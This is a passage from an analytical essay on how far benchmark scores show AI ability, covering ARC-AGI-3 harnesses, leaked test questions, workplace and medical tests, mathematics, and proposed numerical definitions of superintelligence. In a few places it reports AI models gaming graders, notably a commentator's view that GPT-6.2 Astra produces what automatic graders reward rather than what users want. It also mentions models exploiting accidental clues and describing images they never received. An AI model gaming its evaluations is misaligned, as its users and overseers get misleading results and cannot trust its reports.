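| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness even changes which model scores best. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but loses to it by two points with the adapter.

### Which harness is fair?

OpenAI started the dispute in July, when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used "compaction", which summarises a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced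 about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that its models are trained to work with these settings and that its customers use the models this way.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats every company's model alike. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

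It also had evidence that a specially built harness can produce misleading scores. A team at Duke University developed one using a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but still scored 0% on another. The harness contained human ideas that suited some games, so a high score partly reflected those ideas.

This objection doesn't apply to a general memory setting. Chollet accepted the distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He thought companies could use different settings as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

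The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their earlier thinking instead of starting again from their notes after each move. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions or testing how well a model takes notes. Other additions would give the model an advantage over people. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run its own programs, but warned that those results describe the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such tools.

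After OpenAI declared an AGI era based on the 99.9% score, The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed the score to the software around Astra. The harness did matter a great deal, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at its lowest reasoning setting, far above its best score with the standard harness. But most of the improvement since July came from the model. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of memory, and that model reached only 38.3%, on easier games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and Astra scored 62.7%.

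Whether Astra's standard score beats humans also depends on the human baseline. The score, 62.7%, is well below the 100% that ARC Prize assigns to humans but above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, and Astra played harder games. Even with the less favourable harness, Astra probably did better than the average person who took the test.

### Refuting a claim without being able to confirm it

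ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It says it made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules with no element of chance, and definite goals, so they leave out much of the real world's complexity.

The foundation's publicity had sometimes suggested a closer link between the benchmark and AGI. In April it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Semafor headlined its article "AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives." A reader could reasonably have concluded that closing the gap would mean AGI had arrived.

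Both positions can be consistent, because failing a test can count against a claim even if passing it wouldn't establish the claim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's argument that a true AGI must be able to solve the games, since ordinary people can do so without help. If he is right, a system that can't solve them isn't AGI. But it doesn't follow that any system that can solve them is AGI, just as passing an eye test doesn't prove that someone can drive.

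The argument from failure has two weak points. A system may fail because of the harness, as GPT-5.6 Sol partly did, and most human attempts failed too, although nobody concludes that those people lack general intelligence. ARC Prize's definition requires AGI to be able to learn whatever any human can, so a score of 60% counts against a claim of AGI. Genewein and colleagues use a definition based on the median human, under which 60% may be more than enough. A score below 1% counts against the claim under either definition, provided the harness is fair.

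A pass is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often systems that are not general would pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is general, and is sure that any general system would pass. If one in five non-general systems would also pass, a pass raises the probability to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

If nine in ten would pass, it rises only to about 11%.

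A system that isn't general is more likely to pass if it has trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of its benchmark. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt never mentioned it. The differences between the public and private games in ARC-AGI-3 make such training less effective, but a developer could still generate many new games to train on.

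The 2026 competition gives some idea of what a specialised system can do. Entries had to be open source and run offline. The winner, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the games reserved for the contest, according to Faisal. That was too low to win the $700,000 grand prize, but well above the 48% estimated for the average tester on the easier public games. The winning system is presumably much less general than Astra, so beating the average tester on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of general intelligence. A score near 100% is stronger evidence, because so far only the leading general-purpose models have achieved it.

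ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. Software can detect when a player has completed a level in ARC-AGI-3, but people often disagree about whether an idea is new, so ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to score.

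## From the test to the ability it is named after

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to measure the ability to learn new tasks, but the benchmark measures only how efficiently a system plays unfamiliar computer games. Most benchmarks have a similar gap between what they test and the ability they are named after, which is the problem of construct validity. The gap matters because many people need a system that can do chemistry, and few need one just to answer multiple-choice questions about it.

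### Why an exam can work for people and fail for machines

Psychologists can't directly observe an ability such as reasoning, so they check a test against other evidence. People who do well on a reasoning test should also do well on other reasoning tests, and later in jobs that require reasoning. If they do, schools and employers have grounds to trust the score.

That evidence comes from people and may not apply to machines. An exam only has to cover abilities that differ among its candidates. The bar exam doesn't test whether a future lawyer can find a letter in a pile of files, remember what a client said last week or notice that an instruction makes no sense, because nearly everyone who takes it can do all of this. A machine might pass without any of these abilities.

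People also tend to pick up related skills together. A member of the mushroom society who can name 95 of the 100 photographs has probably spent years in the woods, so she also knows where each species grows and how it looks when it is old. A system trained only on photographs could name the same 95 without having learned either of these things.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made this argument about AI for years. In 2024 the journal Nature reported that AI "now beats humans at basic tasks", based on benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension". Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, replied that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. The benchmark's makers chose the name to describe what they hope it measures. She wrote that a high score can mislead because the questions may have been in the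 training data, or because the system may rely on patterns from similar questions or exploit accidental clues. Even without these problems, an AI's score may not predict real-world performance the way a person's score does.

Mitchell's argument shows that the inference from a test score to an ability needs evidence, but the inference may still be correct in a particular case. For example, a system that scores well on a reading test may also read well.

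### Performance and competence

A score can also understate a system's ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it shows under the conditions of a test. For example, a person who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the grammar.

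Firestone argues that researchers often treat a difference in performance as a difference in competence. For example, a machine can seem deeply flawed when a tiny change to an image's pixels makes it mistake one object for another. But some of these changes are too faint for human eyes to detect, so people never face the same test. He recommends "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers give machines human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. If a machine must choose from a fixed list of labels, for instance, people should choose from the same list.

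*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where researchers had concluded too much from a failure. Earlier work suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, which let later stages of processing influence earlier ones. Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary.

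The distinction also applies to success. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture she gave, describes both kinds of error in one experiment. Her group gave people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, simple visual puzzles from the ConceptARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The group also asked the people and models to state the rule in words.

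When the models produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, their rule was wrong or relied on something irrelevant, such as the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts. With images instead of text, the models sometimes stated the right rule but got the size of the grid wrong, so accuracy understated their grasp.

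The rule a model states is imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer, although Mitchell reports that the rules almost always matched the grids the models drew. The results also predate the models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3's private games would be hard to explain by accidental clues alone, because the model had to discover new rules and then use them over many moves.

### Shortcuts, leaked questions and tuning

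Mitchell's best example of an accidental clue is a program that identified skin cancers from photographs. It relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. The program could score well on similar photographs but fail in a clinic that never uses rulers.

She compares such cases to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A panel of investigators concluded in 1904 that its abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, and the horse failed. It had been reading the questioners' faces to know when to stop tapping. More questions from people who knew the answers would only have raised confidence in the wrong conclusion.

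Researchers can test AI models similarly, by removing what the task supposedly requires. In the chest X-ray study, a model could answer without the image, which shows that shortcuts persisted in 2026. Futurism's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI* mentions models that described detailed findings from medical images they were never given.

Overlap between training and test questions is an older problem. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the 2019 language model BART correctly answered 76% of the questions that overlapped with its training data but under 2% of those it had not seen. If half of a test overlapped with the training data, such a model would score about 39%, which measures neither its recall of old questions nor its ability to answer new ones.

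Modern models answer unseen questions far better than BART did, so a result this extreme would be surprising today. But leaks still occur. Gemini 3 Deep Think recently used ARC's colour code without being given it, which is evidence that it had been exposed to the benchmark's format, though this doesn't show that it had memorised answers. Outsiders can rarely settle such cases because companies don't publish their training data. Private questions and questions written after training has ended help avoid leaks.

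A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without seeing its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave older and newer models the same extra practice on exam-style questions. This removed much of the newer models' advantage over older ones trained with similar amounts of computation. The newer models had apparently already practiced more on that kind of exam.

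Selective reporting has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of two points, the highest score will on average be about four points too high.

Tuning is probably the best documented of these problems in current models. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgment, based partly on other users' reports, but we would expect this result if developers train models against automatic graders.

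Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the study of exam practice, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). Benchmarks have driven progress despite their faults, partly because they can rank systems correctly even when the scores are too high. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, a well-known image benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed.

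This helps someone who only wants to choose the best model, but not someone applying a threshold, because a threshold depends on the score itself. A model that scores 96% on the old photographs could score 83% on the new ones, and would then pass a 95% threshold only on the old set.

### What many benchmarks show together

If every benchmark has its own flaws, combining many benchmarks might cancel out some of those flaws. Psychologists combine tests using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

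Kearns applied several versions of the method to 4,395 language models and 19 kinds of question, from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. In a standard analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Earlier researchers had called a similar factor "artificial general ability".

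Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In his own analysis, he explicitly includes model size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. He finds three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They roughly correspond to simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some feel for language, and keeping track of many steps.

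The evidence against a general factor is weaker than this suggests. Size explained less than half of the variation in the dominant factor. An analysis that used the S-shaped curve but left out model size split the variation almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have removed the dominant factor. A factor related to size can still be a real ability, just as children's abilities are real even though older children do better on most tests than younger ones.

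Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict scores on a kind of question left out of the analysis. The factors gave better predictions than a rival method on 12 of 19 kinds, and their average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the rival, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models tested were openly available, and many were presumably variants of one another, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

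Epoch AI took a different approach. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, two units above scores 98%, and three units above scores 99.8%. Near the top, a large gain in capability therefore barely changes the score. Harder benchmarks solve this, because the scale can connect two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

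Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On their combined scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. To interpret these numbers, they compared them with METR's "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median benchmark with enough data explained 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

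Their formula gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. If capability had kept rising at their estimated 0.55 units a year, the horizon would have been about 40 hours in November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on newer and harder tasks. That is fairly close for an extrapolation over more than a year.

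So benchmark scores do contain information about what else a model can do. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems and are themselves a benchmark, so the agreement is weak evidence of how well a model would do legal work or nursing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that requires recognising places in images. The scale also inherits its benchmarks' errors and their bias towards subjects such as mathematics.

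### The same model at tests and at work

GPT-6 Astra shows how much a score can depend on the kind of task.

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn games without instructions | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 96.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete paid freelance projects | About 21% |
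| GDPx | Complete long assignments in simulated workplaces | 9.6% |

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real freelance projects, such as design, animation and architectural drawing. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's finished work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice Astra's score.

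A score of 41.3% may be closer to human level than it looks. A second freelancer of equal skill would not match or beat the first on every project, so a typical professional would probably score well below 100%. But clients also expect a freelancer to ask questions and make revisions, and comparing finished files measures little of that.

GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored 12% at launch on 2 November. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* identifies that model as Claude Opus 5.5. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on 26 November.

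The low scores don't mean AI can do only a tenth of office work. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the most advanced models to be most valuable, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Safety filters also blocked some work, and without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, GPT-6 Astra would have come first at launch. A score of 12% alone also doesn't show whether a professional would have scored 90% or 30% within the eight-hour limit.

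Strict scoring lowers the scores further. AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would take people several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered across emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. A system that met each of 20 independent criteria 84% of the time would also meet all of them on about 3% of tasks. Its work might be mostly right and still need a careful person to find the mistakes. Stronger models also made mistakes that were harder to notice, such as missing a detail that only emerges from several documents together.

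Tests seem to differ from work largely in whether the task includes the information needed to do it. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, contains tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched people on it. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* observed that models did well when they were given all the instructions and data, and less well in occupations that require people to infer what a client wants.

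GDPx removes that help. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a GDPx finance task in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. A model from 2025 came close to professionals on GDPval, while much stronger models mostly score zero on GDPx's finance tasks. The tasks differ in other ways too, so missing context probably explains only part of the gap.

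AI models can struggle to read even a single professional document. Surge AI wrote 100 tasks about documents such as loan agreements and wiring diagrams. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on them and 94.6% on GPQA Diamond. Surge sells data for training AI and so benefits from showing where models fall short, but OpenAI itself reported the 30.7% score.

### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

Some of the largest reported leads over professionals are in medicine. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which language models act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. It correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

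The test was more realistic than a written exam. The doctor or system began with a short description of the patient and had to ask for everything else, and each medical test had a price. But the 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally send such patients to specialists, and they worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet searches. Their score of about 20% measures how well generalists do alone on some of the hardest published cases, which is very different from how well hospitals diagnose them.

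Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, published in *Science* in October, in which the physicians had reference materials. MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the very hard cases and the physicians on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. If access to references explains most of the rise in the physicians' score from 20% to 36%, the original conditions had nearly halved it. But the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians is still so large that better conditions would probably not have closed it.

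MAI-DxO did slightly worse on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, although people found the typical ones easier. One possible reason is that journals publish cases with a definite answer and enough clues to reach it, while emergency patients often leave without either. MAI-DxO may also have memorised the journal's cases, since they are published. Microsoft's 2025 study checked for this by setting the newest cases aside, and accuracy on them was similar.

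Testing a system on a collection of solved puzzles also doesn't show how often it raises false alarms. Suppose that one in 1,000 patients with a cough has a rare disease, and that a system always spots it but also wrongly suspects it in 2% of the others. The system would look perfect on a benchmark where every patient has an unusual disease, but among patients with a cough it would raise about 20 false alarms for every real case.

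The Nature Medicine article *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists eight studies, not including Microsoft's. AI beat physicians in all eight, but most used written cases or actors instead of real patients, and in several the physicians had to communicate through an unfamiliar text chat. The article concludes that AI's clinical reasoning is advancing rapidly, but that the studies don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

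One of the eight allows a rough comparison between tidy written cases and messy real ones. OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on management decisions, such as which treatment to choose, compared with 34% for physicians. When it gave second opinions on 76 real emergency patients, it scored 67.1%, compared with 55.3% for physicians, a lead of nine patients. The tasks were different and o1 is now an old model, but the much smaller lead on real patients is a reason to be cautious about results from written cases.

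A model also has to communicate its diagnosis to the patient. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,300 members of the public medical scenarios to work through. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. Users left out important details or overlooked correct suggestions. Newer models may ask better questions, but testing a model alone wouldn't show whether they do.

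Safety also needs its own tests. On NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 real requests for specialist advice, some models gave, in up to 22.2% of cases, recommendations that could cause severe harm. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that safety scores were only moderately related to scores on tests of medical knowledge.

Few evaluations of medical AI resemble clinical practice. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review that found only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient data. According to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026), a Nature Medicine article calls for standard tests that are built around clinical tasks and as complex as real cases, before hospitals deploy systems that companies describe as superintelligent. On present evidence,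 MAI-DxO is probably superhuman at diagnosing simulated cases when compared with generalists. "Medical superintelligence" would also have to cover treatment, physical examination, communication and much else.

### Mathematics, where the scores carried over

The best evidence that a benchmark can measure the ability in its name comes from mathematics. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains problems meant to resemble short research projects. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

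It was reasonable to doubt that high scores on FrontierMath showed research ability. Its problems require a final answer that software can check, such as a number, so a model can sometimes find the answer without being able to prove it. The problems also have known solutions, so a system could in principle master them and still be useless on questions that nobody has answered.

That objection is now much weaker. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, was ready the next day. In November, the company Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum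 computers. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, was also proved with AI that month.

A broader count, less open to selective reporting, points the same way. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. AI also did not appear to succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a theorem. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

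Scores and discoveries therefore rose together, as we would expect if the benchmark measured mathematical ability. The match isn't exact, because some of the proofs came from unreleased models or teams of agents, and 68 of the top 100 problems were still open. Mathematicians also have to choose which questions are worth asking, and neither FrontierMath nor a list of famous problems tests that. But Mitchell's claim that benchmark scores rarely predict real-world ability no longer holds in mathematics.

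Mathematics has several advantages over office work. A mathematical problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, whereas an office assignment may depend on a file that nobody mentioned. Success also means the same thing in training, on the test and in research, because a proof is either valid or not. Even experts disagree about the quality of office work, and Under30CEO reports that GDPval's human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

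Reliable checking also makes repeated attempts useful. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a conjecture on each try, independently of the others. After 500 tries, the chance of at least one valid proof is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and the checker picks out the valid one. A lawyer who receives 500 draft contracts, five of them good, has no such way to find the good ones. A system that almost always fails can therefore be valuable in mathematics and nearly worthless in an office.

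Differences in training may matter as well. Developers can generate huge numbers of mathematical problems and reward a model whenever its answer passes an automatic check, but they have no equally easy and reliable way to judge a business plan. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

If these explanations are right, scores should carry over first to office tasks that have definite answers. Finance provides some evidence of this. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on Mercor's month-end accounts, while nearly every model scored zero on the finance tasks in GDPx. Mercor's tasks also required searching company files, so searching alone can't explain the zeros. Mercor asked for figures that an accountant could mark right or wrong, whereas work on a company purchase also involves deciding which facts matter. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%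 on the Remote Labor Index in just over a year suggests that models are improving at less well-defined work too.

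## Proposals to define superintelligence by numbers

A single benchmark tests only a small part of what people can do, so some researchers have proposed rules that cover many abilities. Such a rule has to specify which tasks count, how far ahead of people a system must be, and how to combine the results. Most proposals specify only one of these precisely.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI", which ranks a system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. A system is "Competent" at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and it is "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The comparison includes only people with the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. A system can reach a level in one narrow field or across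 a wide range of non-physical tasks. Only a system that is Superhuman across the wide range is called "artificial superintelligence".

The scale defines its human comparison group better than most benchmarks do, and it separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are. Genewein and colleagues base their definition of AGI on the scale's Competent level. They set the bar for superintelligence at large groups of experts, which is higher than the scale's top level.

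The top level is hard to establish by testing people. Suppose that researchers test 100 skilled adults, and that a system is truly at the 99th percentile. The chance that it beats all 100 is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

So a Virtuoso system would often look Superhuman. Testing 1,000 adults would make that mistake very unlikely, but a system at the 99.9th percentile would then have the same 37% chance of beating everyone. Researchers can't distinguish "better than everyone" from "better than all but a few", however many people they test.

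The scale also leaves the list of tasks to a future benchmark. A general system has to reach a level on "most" tasks, so whether it qualifies can depend on how the list is divided. If each branch of mathematics counts as a task, a system that beats everyone at six branches but is very poor at four kinds of office work is Superhuman at six tasks out of ten. If mathematics counts as a single task, the same system is Superhuman at one task out of five.

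### Ten abilities and one average

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. It uses a fixed list of ten abilities, worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test scores.

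GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from one conversation to the next. Much stronger models have come out since, so these totals now mainly illustrate the method.

A score of 100% on this scale means AGI, and no system can score higher. An AI that proves famous conjectures gets the same 10% for mathematics as one that only matches a well-educated adult. The scale can therefore measure how far a system falls short of AGI but not how far it exceeds it.

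The total can also hide uneven abilities. A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth averages 91, the same as a system that scores 91 on all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly limited by having no long-term memory.

Other ways of combining the ten scores separate the two systems:

| Method | Nine abilities at 100, one at 10 | All ten abilities at 91 |
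|---|---|---|
| Average | 91 | 91 |
| Geometric mean | 79 | 91 |
| Geometric mean with a penalty for unevenness | 25 | 91 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 91 |

The geometric mean of the ten scores is the tenth root of their product. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* multiplies this mean by a penalty for unevenness, which is the square root of the ratio of the lowest score to the median score. For an uneven system with a lowest score of 10 and a median of 100, the penalty is √(10/100), or about 0.32.

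None of these methods is right for every purpose. If a job needs all ten abilities, the weakest one may determine whether the system can do it, so the lowest score is the most informative. A system that can't remember last week would struggle to run a project for a year, however good it is at mathematics. But a system that translates documents doesn't need to hear, and if hearing were its lowest score, judging it by that score would make it look useless.

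Another problem with the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 would have scored 0% instead of 57%, and a brilliant mathematician who is deaf would also score 0%. Publishing all ten scores is safer, but someone still has to decide which profiles count as "general" or "superintelligent".

### A lead measured in standard errors

The Kardashev-style scale also has a numerical rule for superintelligence itself. It takes its name from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. The scale divides tasks into families, such as web research or software projects, and compares the system with a group of experts who work under the same limits. In each family, the system must satisfy

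*d* / (*s* / √*n*) ≥ 2

where *d* is its average lead over the experts, *s* is the standard deviation of the lead from task to task, and *n* is the number of tasks. The quantity *s*/√*n* is the standard error of the lead. The value 2 is the paper's example, and whoever runs the test would have to announce the actual value beforehand.

This formula tests whether a lead is real, not how large it is. Suppose a system leads the experts by one point out of 100, with a standard deviation of ten points. On 100 tasks, the ratio is 1/(10/10), or 1, and the system fails. On 400 tasks, the same system with the same one-point lead has a ratio of 1/(10/20), or 2, and passes.

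With the same standard deviation, the smallest lead that passes depends on the length of the test:

| Tasks in the family | Smallest lead that passes |
|---|---|
| 5, the minimum the paper suggests | 8.9 points |
| 100 | 2 points |
| 400 | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points |

A short test can also fail a system that is truly better. Suppose there are 20 families and the system is better in all of them, with an expected ratio of 3 in each. In any one family, chance will still push the measured ratio below 2 about 16% of the time. If the families are independent, the system has only about a 3% chance of passing all 20.

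The rule would work better with a minimum lead. For example, it could require the whole 95% interval for the lead to be above ten points. A system with a one-point lead would then almost never pass, and a longer test would make its failure clearer. But this works only if the experts score far enough below the maximum. If they score 95 out of 100, no system can lead them by more than five points.

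The scale also requires that the system be able to improve itself without the improvement slowing down much. The system must coordinate well, give accurate probabilities and, if it has a body, act reliably in the physical world. It must do more work per dollar than nearly any competitor, and regularly find and adopt new tools. Its overall index must be two large steps above the level it had when it first qualified as AGI. If that level was 0.9 and each step halves the remaining distance to 1, the index must reach 0.975.

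These extra requirements stop a system from qualifying through a trivial lead alone, but some of them have little to do with the usual meaning of superintelligence. A system that far surpassed every expert in every field would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, but it would not qualify here if its developers had switched off its ability to change itself. The index also has a ceiling, because each ability counts only up to a reference level, such as the performance of an expert team.

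The paper includes a proof that a system at an earlier level, which it calls "baby AGI", will eventually become superintelligent. The proof assumes that every ability below the required mark, and the system's lead over experts, will keep rising at some minimum rate for each unit of resources spent. Anything that keeps rising at a minimum rate will eventually reach any fixed mark. People disagree about whether the assumption is true of AI, and the paper offers no evidence on it. It tested no real systems and released no tasks.

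### SuperARC: superintelligence as flawless prediction

*SuperARC*, published by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2026, tested real systems without comparing them with people. The test is based on the idea that understanding something means finding a short description of it that also predicts what comes next. Newton's laws, for example, compress a huge number of planetary observations into a few equations.

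In the main test, an AI model sees a short sequence of zeros and ones and must produce a formula that generates it. For the sequence 0101010101, a model could give three kinds of correct answer. It could find a rule, such as "repeat 01 five times". It could list the positions of the ones, which are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or it could simply copy the sequence. The score is

*δ*₁*ρ*₁ + *δ*₂*ρ*₂/10 + *δ*₃*ρ*₃/100

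where *ρ*₁, *ρ*₂ and *ρ*₃ are the shares of sequences that the model answered with a rule, a list of positions and a copy. Each *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the answers compressed the sequences. A model that finds an ideal rule every time scores 1, and one that copies everything scores at most 0.01.

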